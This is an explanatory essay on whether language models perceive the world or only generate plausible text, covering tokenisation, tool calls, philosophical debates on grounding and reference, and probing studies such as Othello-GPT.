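# Whether Language Models Perceive the World or Only Generate Plausible Text

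## What a language model takes in, and what perceiving would require

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of what a model has learned about the world comes from text that people wrote. When it answers, its only new information is what a user or a program supplies, such as a question, a document, a photograph or search engine results. Its answers can still read as if they came from someone who had observed what they describe. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such answers could ever express perception or understanding of the world, or whether they are only plausible continuations of the text before them. Much of that disagreement depends on how the models work.

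### Tokens, weights and context

Before a model processes any text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The pieces need not be units of meaning. GPT-4, for example, received "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In a step called attention, the model revises the numbers for each token based on other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the numbers for "it" come to reflect "class".

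At the end of all this the model gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes that probability as

$$p_\theta(X_{k+1} \mid X_{1:k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $X_{1:k}$ for the tokens so far and $X_{k+1}$ for a possible next token. The probability of a whole text of $K$ tokens is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(X_1, \dots, X_K) = p_\theta(X_1) \cdot p_\theta(X_2 \mid X_1) \cdots p_\theta(X_K \mid X_{1:K-1})$$

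If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 after a question, and gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "Yes", the two-token reply "Yes." has a probability of 0.3. To generate text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

The formula depends on only two things, the weights and the tokens so far, so anything about the world that affects an answer has to come through one of them. Models that accept images take them in alongside the tokens. The second source is usually called the context, meaning all the text and other input a model has when it produces its next token. A model's stored knowledge is what it can answer from its weights when the context doesn't contain the answer.

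The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, developers start from random numbers and run the model over a very large body of text, often trillions of words, adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. For a collection of $N$ texts, the aim is to find

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta\big(X^{(i)}_{1:K_i}\big)$$

This expression contains no term for truth. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the resulting model as one that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example answers, and then often on human preferences. People rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a score, and training pushes the first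 model towards high-scoring responses. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before answering. Afterwards the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so a conversation changes only the context.

A chatbot's model receives a conversation as one long sequence, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the format used by its gpt-oss models lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The system message states the date at which the training text ends and the current date, so the model receives even today's date as text that a program inserted.

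### A tool call, step by step

A model has no stored knowledge of this afternoon's weather, because its weights are fixed and its training text stops at some date. Developers supply such information through tools, which are outside programs whose output they feed into the context.

In an example from OpenAI's guide, the developer's message describes a function that looks up the current weather and lists the arguments it accepts. A user asks about San Francisco. The model writes a short working note that it needs the function, then a request containing the function's name and a location, then a special token that signals the surrounding program to stop generating. So far the model has produced only text. The program reads the request, runs the function and gets back a line of data: sunny, temperature 20. It inserts that line, called the tool result, in a new message under the tool's name and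 gives the model the whole sequence, starting from the system message. The model then continues predicting tokens, with "sunny" and "20" now among those it predicts from.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's format differs from OpenAI's in one detail. OpenAI gives tool results their own role, while Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the program return them inside a message with the user's role, in a block labelled as a tool result. The sample result on that page is the text "15 degrees".

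Tools also fail, and their failures can appear in the context in different ways. If a weather service is down, the program can return the error message and flag it as an error, so the model receives a plain statement that something went wrong. Anthropic's format also permits an empty result, which leaves the context with a request for the weather followed by a blank.

### Four answers about rain in Oslo

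Suppose a user asks a model whether it is raining in Oslo, and the model answers that it is. The model could have produced that answer in four ways.

| Case | What the context holds | What the "yes" can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Weights alone | The question | Patterns in the training text |
| (b) The user's word | The question, and the user's remark that it is raining | What the user said |
| (c) A weather tool | The question, a request, and a result that reads "rain" | What the weather service returned |
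| (d) An empty result | The question, a request, and a result with no content | Patterns in the training text, as in (a) |

If it happens to be raining, the sentence is true in all four cases, so its truth doesn't distinguish them. They can be distinguished by what the model would have said on a dry day. In (a), it would still have said yes. A date in the system message might make "yes" more likely in a wet month than in a dry one, but the answer still wouldn't depend on whether it was raining that day. In (b), the answer would have been different if the user had looked out of the window and told the model what they saw. In (c), it would have been different if the service was working and the model used the result. In (d), the answer is as unconnected to the weather as in (a), but it is more misleading because the conversation looks as if the model checked.

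The qualification about (c) matters because a model can have a correct tool result in its context and still answer from its weights. We can test this by keeping the question the same, changing "rain" to "dry" in the result, and seeing whether the answer changes. The degree to which the answer would change is its input dependence. A model that says yes to both versions has given answer (a) without using the tool result.

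### Generating, understanding, knowing by report, perceiving

No one disputes that a model generated the text of all four answers one token at a time, but this leaves open whether anything else was happening.

One candidate for what perceiving requires is understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if a single internal representation connects the many descriptions of one thing. It has "state-of-the-world" understanding if links between such representations capture particular facts and update when those facts change. It has principled understanding if it relies on a general rule rather than memorised cases. On this account, a model might understand rain rather well, connecting it with clouds, umbrellas and wet roads,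 without having any information about whether it is raining in Oslo. The same is true of a meteorologist in a windowless room, whereas a rain gauge responds to rain without understanding anything.

Knowing something by report is also different from perceiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes a deaf person who is ready to believe that music is playing next door because somebody said so. The belief may be correct and well founded, but the person does not hear the music. Answer (b) is at best this kind of knowledge.

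In (c), the informant is a machine, and an argument by the philosopher Kendall Walton helps show how this differs from (b). *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* reports that Walton held in 1984 that people literally see their dead relatives when they look at photographs of them. One reason is that the photograph depends on the scene, so if the relative had smiled, the picture would have been different. A careful painting may also depend on the scene, but only by way of the painter's beliefs, whereas a photograph records the scene without relying on anyone's beliefs about it. The user in (b) is like the painter in this respect. A reading from an automatic weather station is closer to the photograph than a forecaster's written bulletin is, though both can arrive as the same kind of tool result. The likeness is partial, because a photograph shows how things looked and a tool result is a line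 of text. Whether reading a tool result could count as perceiving depends on which theory of perception one holds.

Those theories differ widely. Clarke and Beck (2023), in *Border Disputes*, review five ways of marking perception off from thought, among them what it feels like, how far it runs independently of belief, and whether it depends on a present stimulus. They also discuss the view that there is no border to mark. No definition will satisfy everyone, but three working conditions are modest enough for most parties and definite enough to test. For a system to perceive that something is so, it needs an internal state that meets all of them:

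1. The state depends on how things are now.
2. It can be right or wrong about them.
3. It guides what the system does.

The first condition excludes memory and stored knowledge. It allows contact through an intermediary, since human sight also depends on the light that reaches the retina.

The second condition has its critics. The encyclopedia describes someone who sees a red fish in a mirror without realising it is a mirror, so the fish seems to be in front when it is really behind. Most recent philosophers of perception would call that experience inaccurate. Charles Travis and some others reply that an experience merely presents the surroundings, and that error enters only when the person takes them to be a certain way. Anyone who agrees with Travis can apply the condition to the resulting judgement instead. A state also needs more than a cause to be capable of error, as Millière and Buckner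 explain with the example of a frog. Suppose a state in the frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state means whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To call its response to a bee a mistake, one has to say what the state is for, usually by pointing to the history that selected it. A model's training can serve as that history.

Researchers can test the third condition by intervening on a model's internal state. In an example from Millière and Buckner, if erasing the information that a subject is plural makes a model choose the wrong verb form, the model was using that information. By contrast, a model's later layers might still encode the word "rain" from a tool result while the model answers from patterns learned in training instead. That internal state would fail the third condition.

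Answers (a) and (d) fail the first condition. Answer (c) can meet all three, but so can (b) if the user is standing at a window in Oslo. A thermostat arguably meets them too. The conditions are minimum requirements, so they are better at showing that a model did not perceive something than at showing that it did. They also do not distinguish perception from a good report.

Requiring conscious experience would be a much stricter condition. The encyclopedia reserves the word "experience" for states that there is something it is like to have, and some would say that only such states count as perceiving. Clarke and Beck note that many philosophers and scientists disagree, and perception science mostly studies how information is processed. The standard evidence for unconscious perception is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report no visual experience and yet respond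 to what is in front of them. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* mentions a patient known as TN, who walked down a corridor avoiding the obstacles. But according to *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose among four grades of visibility instead of "seen" and "not seen", which suggests that they have weak conscious vision. For language models the dispute can stay open, because experiments that alter a model's input, or that read and alter its internal states, bear on the three working conditions but do not test whether the model experiences anything.

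### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner reject a popular argument that would make all such experiments unnecessary. Its proponents reason that developers trained the model to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does, and it therefore cannot reason or understand, let alone perceive. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They object that post-training optimises the model for other things, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does. In their earlier 2024 survey, they noted that nobody concludes that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains cannot think because they are collections of firing neurons.

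"It predicts the next token" describes the form of a language model's output, but not how the model arrives at its probabilities. To make "yes" likely after a weather result that reads "rain" and "no" likely after one that reads "dry", something in the model has to respond to the difference. That could be a shallow association between words or a detailed representation of a city and its weather, and the formula for next-token prediction is the same in either case.

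Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) discuss the first mistake in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers reworked it as one, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and in their view that is still its function, however many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never refined it for that use. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because post-training reshapes them to answer questions and give advice. This is persuasive about what the models are for, but it says less about what they achieve. One of the aims they list is answering to the user's satisfaction, and a user who asks whether it is raining in Oslo may be satisfied by a confident "yes" even when it is dry there.

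One can also accept that language models predict the next token but reject the inference drawn from it. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact about what these models do, and says in the same passage that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

Exposing the fallacy removes one argument against the idea that models understand or perceive, but it does not show that any model does. A model could still succeed at a given task because it memorised text, and Millière and Buckner accept that models memorise some of their training data word for word. There may also be better arguments from how a model is built. Mathematical results already limit what the standard architecture can compute, and according to the 2024 survey, an argument from next-token prediction would be valid if it came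 with evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the capacity in question. For most of the disputed capacities, Millière and Buckner think researchers have to examine the trained model.

The training objective is still relevant to that examination. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a study of OpenAI's o1 model, starts from the observation that next-word training affects how models behave even on tasks that look nothing like it. The study calls these effects "embers of autoregression" (autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before). Such an effect could produce answer (d), because once a conversation contains a question about rain and a completed request to a weather service, a definite statement about the weather is a likely continuation, whether or not the service returned anything.

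## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to the world

All four answers about Oslo make the same claim, that it is raining there. For that claim to be right or wrong, "Oslo" has to stand for a particular city and "raining" for a kind of weather. Philosophers call this relation reference. A language model learns the word "Oslo" from how people use it alongside other words, and many philosophers and linguists doubt that this is enough for the model's word to refer to the city. If they are right, the model has made no claim that could be true or false, and has only produced a string of characters that the user reads as a claim about Oslo.

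### The dictionary and the octopus

The doubt is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner to more strings of characters, but never to what any of them mean. Harnad thought an adult might just manage to learn this way, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

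That second learner stood for the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People could interpret the symbols, as they interpret the words in a book, but the meaning would come from the people. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own.

Harnad thought the hard part was picking out the things that symbols refer to, so he did not think attaching a camera would be enough. He proposed that a system would need internal copies of what reaches its sensors, so that it could tell one horse from another, and detectors for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The names of categories sorted in this way would be the basic symbols, and definitions could supply the rest. Someone who can recognise rain and snow can learn "sleet" from the words "rain mixed with snow". *How Is Meaning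 Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must learn by other means before a dictionary can explain all the others. Harnad has since put the figure at around a thousand.

Unlike the programs Harnad had in mind, language models compute with vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. This makes vectors less arbitrary than the shapes of symbols. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same worry applies to vectors. They come from patterns in text and are used to produce more text, so it is unclear how any of them could be about rain. Harnad goes further in *Language writ large* (2025), arguing that ChatGPT does not understand because it lacks the direct connection to things, through senses and movement, on which meaning learned through words depends.

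The best-known version of the argument as applied to language models is a thought experiment about an octopus, which Bender and Koller published in 2020 and Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and works out which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and replies to both castaways itself. It uses the signals for "coconut" and "tree" in the right places without ever having connected them with coconuts or trees.

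In Bender and Koller's version, the octopus fails when a castaway asks something like how to build a coconut catapult. Current models usually give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that the castaways might never notice the switch. The original argument included a prediction about behaviour that has since proved wrong. Without that prediction, the argument rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages would mean nothing even if they were perfect, and good conversation can't be evidence against that intuition.

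### The argument from speakers' intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had the right kind of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with the example of a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners could interpret the sentence as true. Her intention therefore settled which claim the sentence made. A speaker's intention can also settle which comparison a sentence makes. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres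 if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people in general. They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks have their meanings only by convention, and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, led her to say "bat".

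Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how the models work. The software that splits text into tokens does so by how often strings occur, so it discards information about which strings are meaningful. It gives "bat" the same vector in both senses. Training then teaches the model to predict tokens. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the network's numbers indicates which kind of data they encode. When users learn something from a chatbot, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, they supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. People could do the same with an ant's trail that happened to spell a sentence in the sand.

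The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks. A model starts with one vector for the word, but attention then revises it using the surrounding words. The model can therefore compute one vector for "bat" in a question about flying mammals and another in a cricket report, and the difference can affect what it writes next. This is close to how Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe an implicit intention, as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. They also argue that any set of vectors can be interpreted in endlessly many ways, but the same is true of any pattern of firing neurons. Something has to connect the activity in Sita's brain with bats, and the replies to the sceptics are proposals about what that is and whether a model could have it too.

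### Inheriting reference from other speakers

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something because of the word's history, whatever the speaker knows. Somebody names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and the chain of use connects later speakers to the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this to language models. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her maths teacher. Her claim is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. Lucy can refer to him, even though her only belief about him is wrong, because she got the name from people who already used it for him.

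Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words in the same way. Its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and they hold that those histories are enough to determine what the forms refer to. People gave Oslo its name, others passed it on, some wrote it down, and developers trained a model on the writing.

Kripke added, however, that whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. If a model cannot intend anything, it seems to fail this condition, and the sceptics' second premise could still be true. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, something like a general intention to belong to a community of speakers, since most people could not describe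 any such intention if asked. They see no clear argument either that models can have this intention or that they can't.

Others try to do without the intention that Kripke required. As Millière and Buckner report, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design serves the same purpose. The intention was meant to ensure that later use of a word continues earlier use, and developers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use. Koch claims this only for proper names and for terms for natural kinds, such as "water". Pepp (2025) drops the condition altogether, pointing out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and that young children use names competently. On Pepp's account, mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference.

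Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention to speak like everyone else would not settle which kind of bat is meant. They raise a similar objection to Cappelen and Dever (2021), who hold that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received with that word in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model learned with that name, then on their view a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This shows that training history alone can't fix reference. But the customer's details would be in the chatbot's context, and people also use context to tell which Muhammad is meant. The objection has little force for a name like "Oslo", which nearly always refers to the same city.

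Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), who compare language models to photocopiers. A copy of a book is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald think a model's output can likewise derive its meaning from the text it was trained on, partly because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and whose writings have the same statistics. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they argue that it cannot have been sensitive to what the words meant.

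The example works only if people could live in our world, mean quite different things by their words, and still write text with exactly the same patterns. That is doubtful if the patterns depend on what people are writing about. Even if such a community is possible, the example does not refute Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, because they hold that what a word refers to depends on its history. Two identical models with different histories could therefore refer to different things.

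### How a model could name something new

Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out a limit of inherited reference, which they call the novel reference problem. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it, and go on using the names. No earlier speaker used those names for those parts, so the model cannot have inherited the names' reference. This challenges the view that models only pass on meanings, because introducing a name seems to require an intention to name something.

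Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Lederman and Mahowald appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most workable way to explain its behaviour. On this view, a model intends a word to stand for the left-hand tower if that is the simplest explanation of what it does with its drawing. Pepp prefers to appeal to a more primitive capacity to have a particular object in mind, which does not depend on language or full-blown beliefs. A model might have this capacity through the way it processes its input and its own earlier output.

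A drawback of Lederman and Mahowald's answer is that it attributes to models the intentions that the photocopier comparison was meant to do without. It also relies on interpretationism, so anyone who rejects that view will reject the answer. Pepp's answer depends on showing that a model really can have an object in mind, which is also disputed. But most of what people ask models does not raise the problem. If a model's training ends before meteorologists name a storm, the model can still get the name from a user or a weather bulletin in its context, and it then inherits the reference in the ordinary way.

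### Meaning from the relations among words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machines exist, and it is hard to point to what "justice" stands for. They draw on conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. Understanding "rain" roughly means being ready to infer "the streets are wet" from "it is raining", and "it isn't raining" from "there is no cloud". Text contains plenty of evidence about these connections because the people who wrote it were using them.

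The view works best for logical words. On a common account, anyone who follows these two rules means "and" by "and":

$$\frac{A \qquad B}{A \text{ and } B} \qquad\qquad \frac{A \text{ and } B}{A} \quad \frac{A \text{ and } B}{B}$$

The first rule lets a person who accepts two claims join them, and the second lets a person who accepts the joint claim accept each part. A language model can learn to follow both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical component called an AND-gate can follow them too. It gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, and nobody thinks it expresses the thought "and". In their view, the rules define a logical word only when the claims being joined are already meaningful.

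Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model which has learned the right pattern of inferences may mean as much by a logical word such as "and" as anything could. But they think this covers only a small, special set of words that do not stand for things in the world. An older difficulty is that if meaning depends on the whole network, a change in any part of it threatens to change the meaning of every word. Another, which Millière and Buckner note, is that Ned Block's original version of the theory had the network mediate between sensory input and behaviour, neither of which a language model has in any straightforward sense.

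"Rain" would have the same connections to other concepts whether the rain was in Oslo, in Bergen or in a novel. Conceptual role might explain the conceptual understanding that Beckmann and Queloz describe, but not how an answer can be about the rain in a particular city.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière take reference head on. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding. In the case of "rain", these would be:

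| Sense of grounding | What it connects the word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Rain |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the sound of rain on a roof |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cloud" and "wet" |
| Communicative | What the other person in the conversation takes "rain" to mean |
| Epistemic | Entries in a store of facts, such as a weather database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it represents. The other kinds connect one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how any of those representations connects to something in the world, such as rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this is true even of sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's solution.

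They then borrow an account of representation that philosophers developed for animals. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

1. The state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is easy to meet, since every effect carries some information about its cause, as smoke does about fire. The second allows a state to be wrong, as when a frog mistakes a bee for a fly. Evolution favoured some cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, these cells respond to an edge that isn't there, which is the same kind of error.

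Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the training text. Those people lived among the things they wrote about, and the text reflects this, even in its tendency to report events in the order they happened. The connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it.

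Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the second condition as the difficult one. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of words, so it would seem to select states for what they reveal about text. Their main answer is that developers later fine-tune models for factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone could meet the condition. Suppose developers train a model only on records of a board game. The legal next moves depend on where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the pieces improves the model's predictions, and training preserves the state because it tracks them. Experiments on models such as Othello-GPT suggest that such states do form.

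That argument is hard to extend to the weather. The moves in a board game determine the position exactly, while a text about Oslo may be a forecast, a memory, a mistake or fiction, and a model has to predict false texts as well as true ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining may be enough in some domains, mainly formally constrained ones. If a model's "rain" refers to rain by their standards, fine-tuning is probably a large part of the reason.

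On their account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which many people find surprising. A model trained on text can meet both conditions, and input from a camera is only more numbers until training has selected states for what they indicate about the scene. In a post about the paper on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of a language model attached to a robot, where the model merely translates spoken commands into commands for a separate controller. The robot moves around the world, but this adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements. Some of the internal states in these systems survive training because they help the robot act successfully, which is the kind of history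 the second condition requires.

Harnad's view is closer to this than the table suggests. In 1990 he described the connection between a horse and the internal detector for horses as purely causal, the result of a history of dealing with horses. Those are nearly the same two conditions. The disagreement is about whether the causal connection can pass entirely through other people's writing.

Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment on the blog post that the account applies to too many systems. Engineers tune the controller in a heating system until its internal states produce the right temperature, so those states too have been selected for guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature in a minimal way. They state explicitly that having states with content does not amount to understanding language or having a mind. But if a heating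 controller can pass their test, passing it is a modest achievement.

### Whether borrowed meaning is enough

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that language models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a question to a conclusion about the world. A person can consult texts and interpret them. A person can also put the question to a model, which processes tokens and returns an output for the person to interpret. For a person in situation $h$, they write $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ for the conclusions that an ideally informed reader could draw from reliable texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ for the conclusions that the model's output conveys to its reader. The model succeeds when

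$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

which means that it adds nothing that the reliable texts would not support. If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" passes, although it leaves out water. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. The formula compares conclusions and ignores how the model reached them. If reliable reports say that it is raining in Oslo, a lucky "yes" from the weights alone passes as well.

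Their diagram also has an arrow from people directly to the world, which stands for experience, but the model's route has no such arrow. The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which on their view is different from learning that it is. They apply this directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière, arguing that even if some state in a model tracks a feature of the world, it does so through text whose writers had already connected their words to things. Photographs and search results do not help, on this view, because they only add more content.

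Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer this with the uranium example. A model's dependence on people explains how its words came to refer, and does not show that they fail to. Floridi and colleagues allow that a model may have referential relations "derivatively", so the two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. The missing arrow in Floridi and colleagues' diagram doesn't settle the matter either, since they drew it that way. Their treatment of tools also fits some cases badly. They class a tool's output as content, which they define as text that people have written, but an unattended weather station produces readings in response to the weather without anyone writing them.

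Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026, in a journal issue dated 2023) argues against the two conditions themselves. The theory behind them was built for creatures like frogs. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so its environment selects for internal states that track flies. Training, by contrast, keeps a language model's internal states if they help produce suitable language. People who rate its answers for accuracy know about the world, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. A cell in the frog's eye is coupled to the fly, because it stops responding when the fly leaves. Fires are only causal ancestors of a model's weights, which don't change when a fire goes out.

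Cojocariu imagines people who settle on Mars and take a language model with them. They soon change how they use "outside", "heavy" and "storm" to suit the new conditions, but the model still suggests that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

The comparison supports the other side more than Cojocariu intends. A map of Earth is useless for finding the way on Mars, but it is still a map of Earth. The model's advice is bad because "outside" and "air" still mean what they meant on Earth. The settlers lack a model that responds to where they are now, but a word can refer to something without responding to it. For example, "Napoleon" still refers to Napoleon, though nobody's use of the name has responded to him since he died. The point about selection is harder to answer. Raters' accuracy scores might select for a connection with the world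 or only for text that satisfies raters, depending on how the rewards work in practice.

Unlike a language model trained only on text, someone who learns about uranium from a book has handled metal and lifted heavy things, and can connect the new word to words learned through that experience. Harnad thinks people need about a thousand such words before they can learn the rest from a dictionary. The model has none, so every word it has is like "uranium". Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. Harnad and Cojocariu think it prevents the model's words from referring to the world. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, it makes no difference to whether a name like "Oslo" refers, because Lucy's experience of other things played no part in connecting her with Peano.

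The case for inherited reference is strongest for names like "Oslo", and it gives fairly good reason to think that a model's "Oslo" refers to the city. The case for "raining" is less secure, since it needs either a looser form of inheritance or a training history that selected for facts about the weather. If both words refer, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether it is raining in Oslo is making a claim about the weather there, and the claim is false on a dry day. That would go some way towards meeting the second of the three working conditions for perceiving, that a state can be right or wrong about how things are, but not the first, that the state depends on how things are now. A historian can refer to the weather at Waterloo without perceiving it, and a model that answers from its weights alone can likewise refer to this afternoon's weather in Oslo and give the same answer whether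 or not it is raining.

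## What a model's weights represent about the world

A model with no information about this afternoon's weather in Oslo can usually still say that the city is in Norway and lies north of Copenhagen. It might produce these answers from many separate word associations. Or it might have learned a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and that the model uses to produce its outputs. In a world model of northern Europe, the relations among the representations of cities would match the actual distances and directions between the cities. Both explanations predict the same answer about Copenhagen, so researchers have to look inside the model to choose between them.

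### Reading a representation and changing it

Activations are the numbers each layer computes for the tokens in a text. The weights determine which activations a text produces, so researchers study activations to find out what training has stored in the weights.

Researchers can test whether a model's activations carry information about some feature of the world, such as latitude. They run the model on the names of thousands of cities and record the activations for each. They then train a small separate program called a probe to predict a city's latitude from its activations, and test the probe on cities left out of its training. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results.

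A successful probe does not show that the model represents latitude, because the probe may have done the learning itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that probes can score well by memorising word identities, so researchers compare them with probes trained on random labels. The information may also have been easy to read from the input before the model processed it. Even if the model computed the information, its output might depend on an entirely different part of the activations.

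Researchers therefore also change the model's activations so that the probe reads a different value, and check whether the output changes to match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe an early example from 2017. Radford and colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when they held that unit at one and negative text when they held it at zero.

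Millière and Buckner suggest a further check for when a model makes a mistake. If a false representation caused the mistake, the probe should read the wrong value at that moment, and correcting the value should correct the output.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both tests to a small model they called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, which change throughout the game.

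The model's training text contained only lists of moves. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares start full. The text did not include the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that square E6 is next to E7. The model learned to predict the next token in 20 million games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

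After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Next they trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes misread 1.7% of squares. Similar probes misread about 26% on a network with random weights, so most of the information came from what Othello-GPT had learned to compute.

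Li and colleagues then gave the model an unfinished game and adjusted its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as holding a black disc instead of a white one. The list of moves stayed the same. If the model's predictions depended on its internal board, they should now match the legal moves on the altered board. The researchers counted each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Across 1,000 cases, it averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered boards. The intervention worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model was not relying on similar games from its training.

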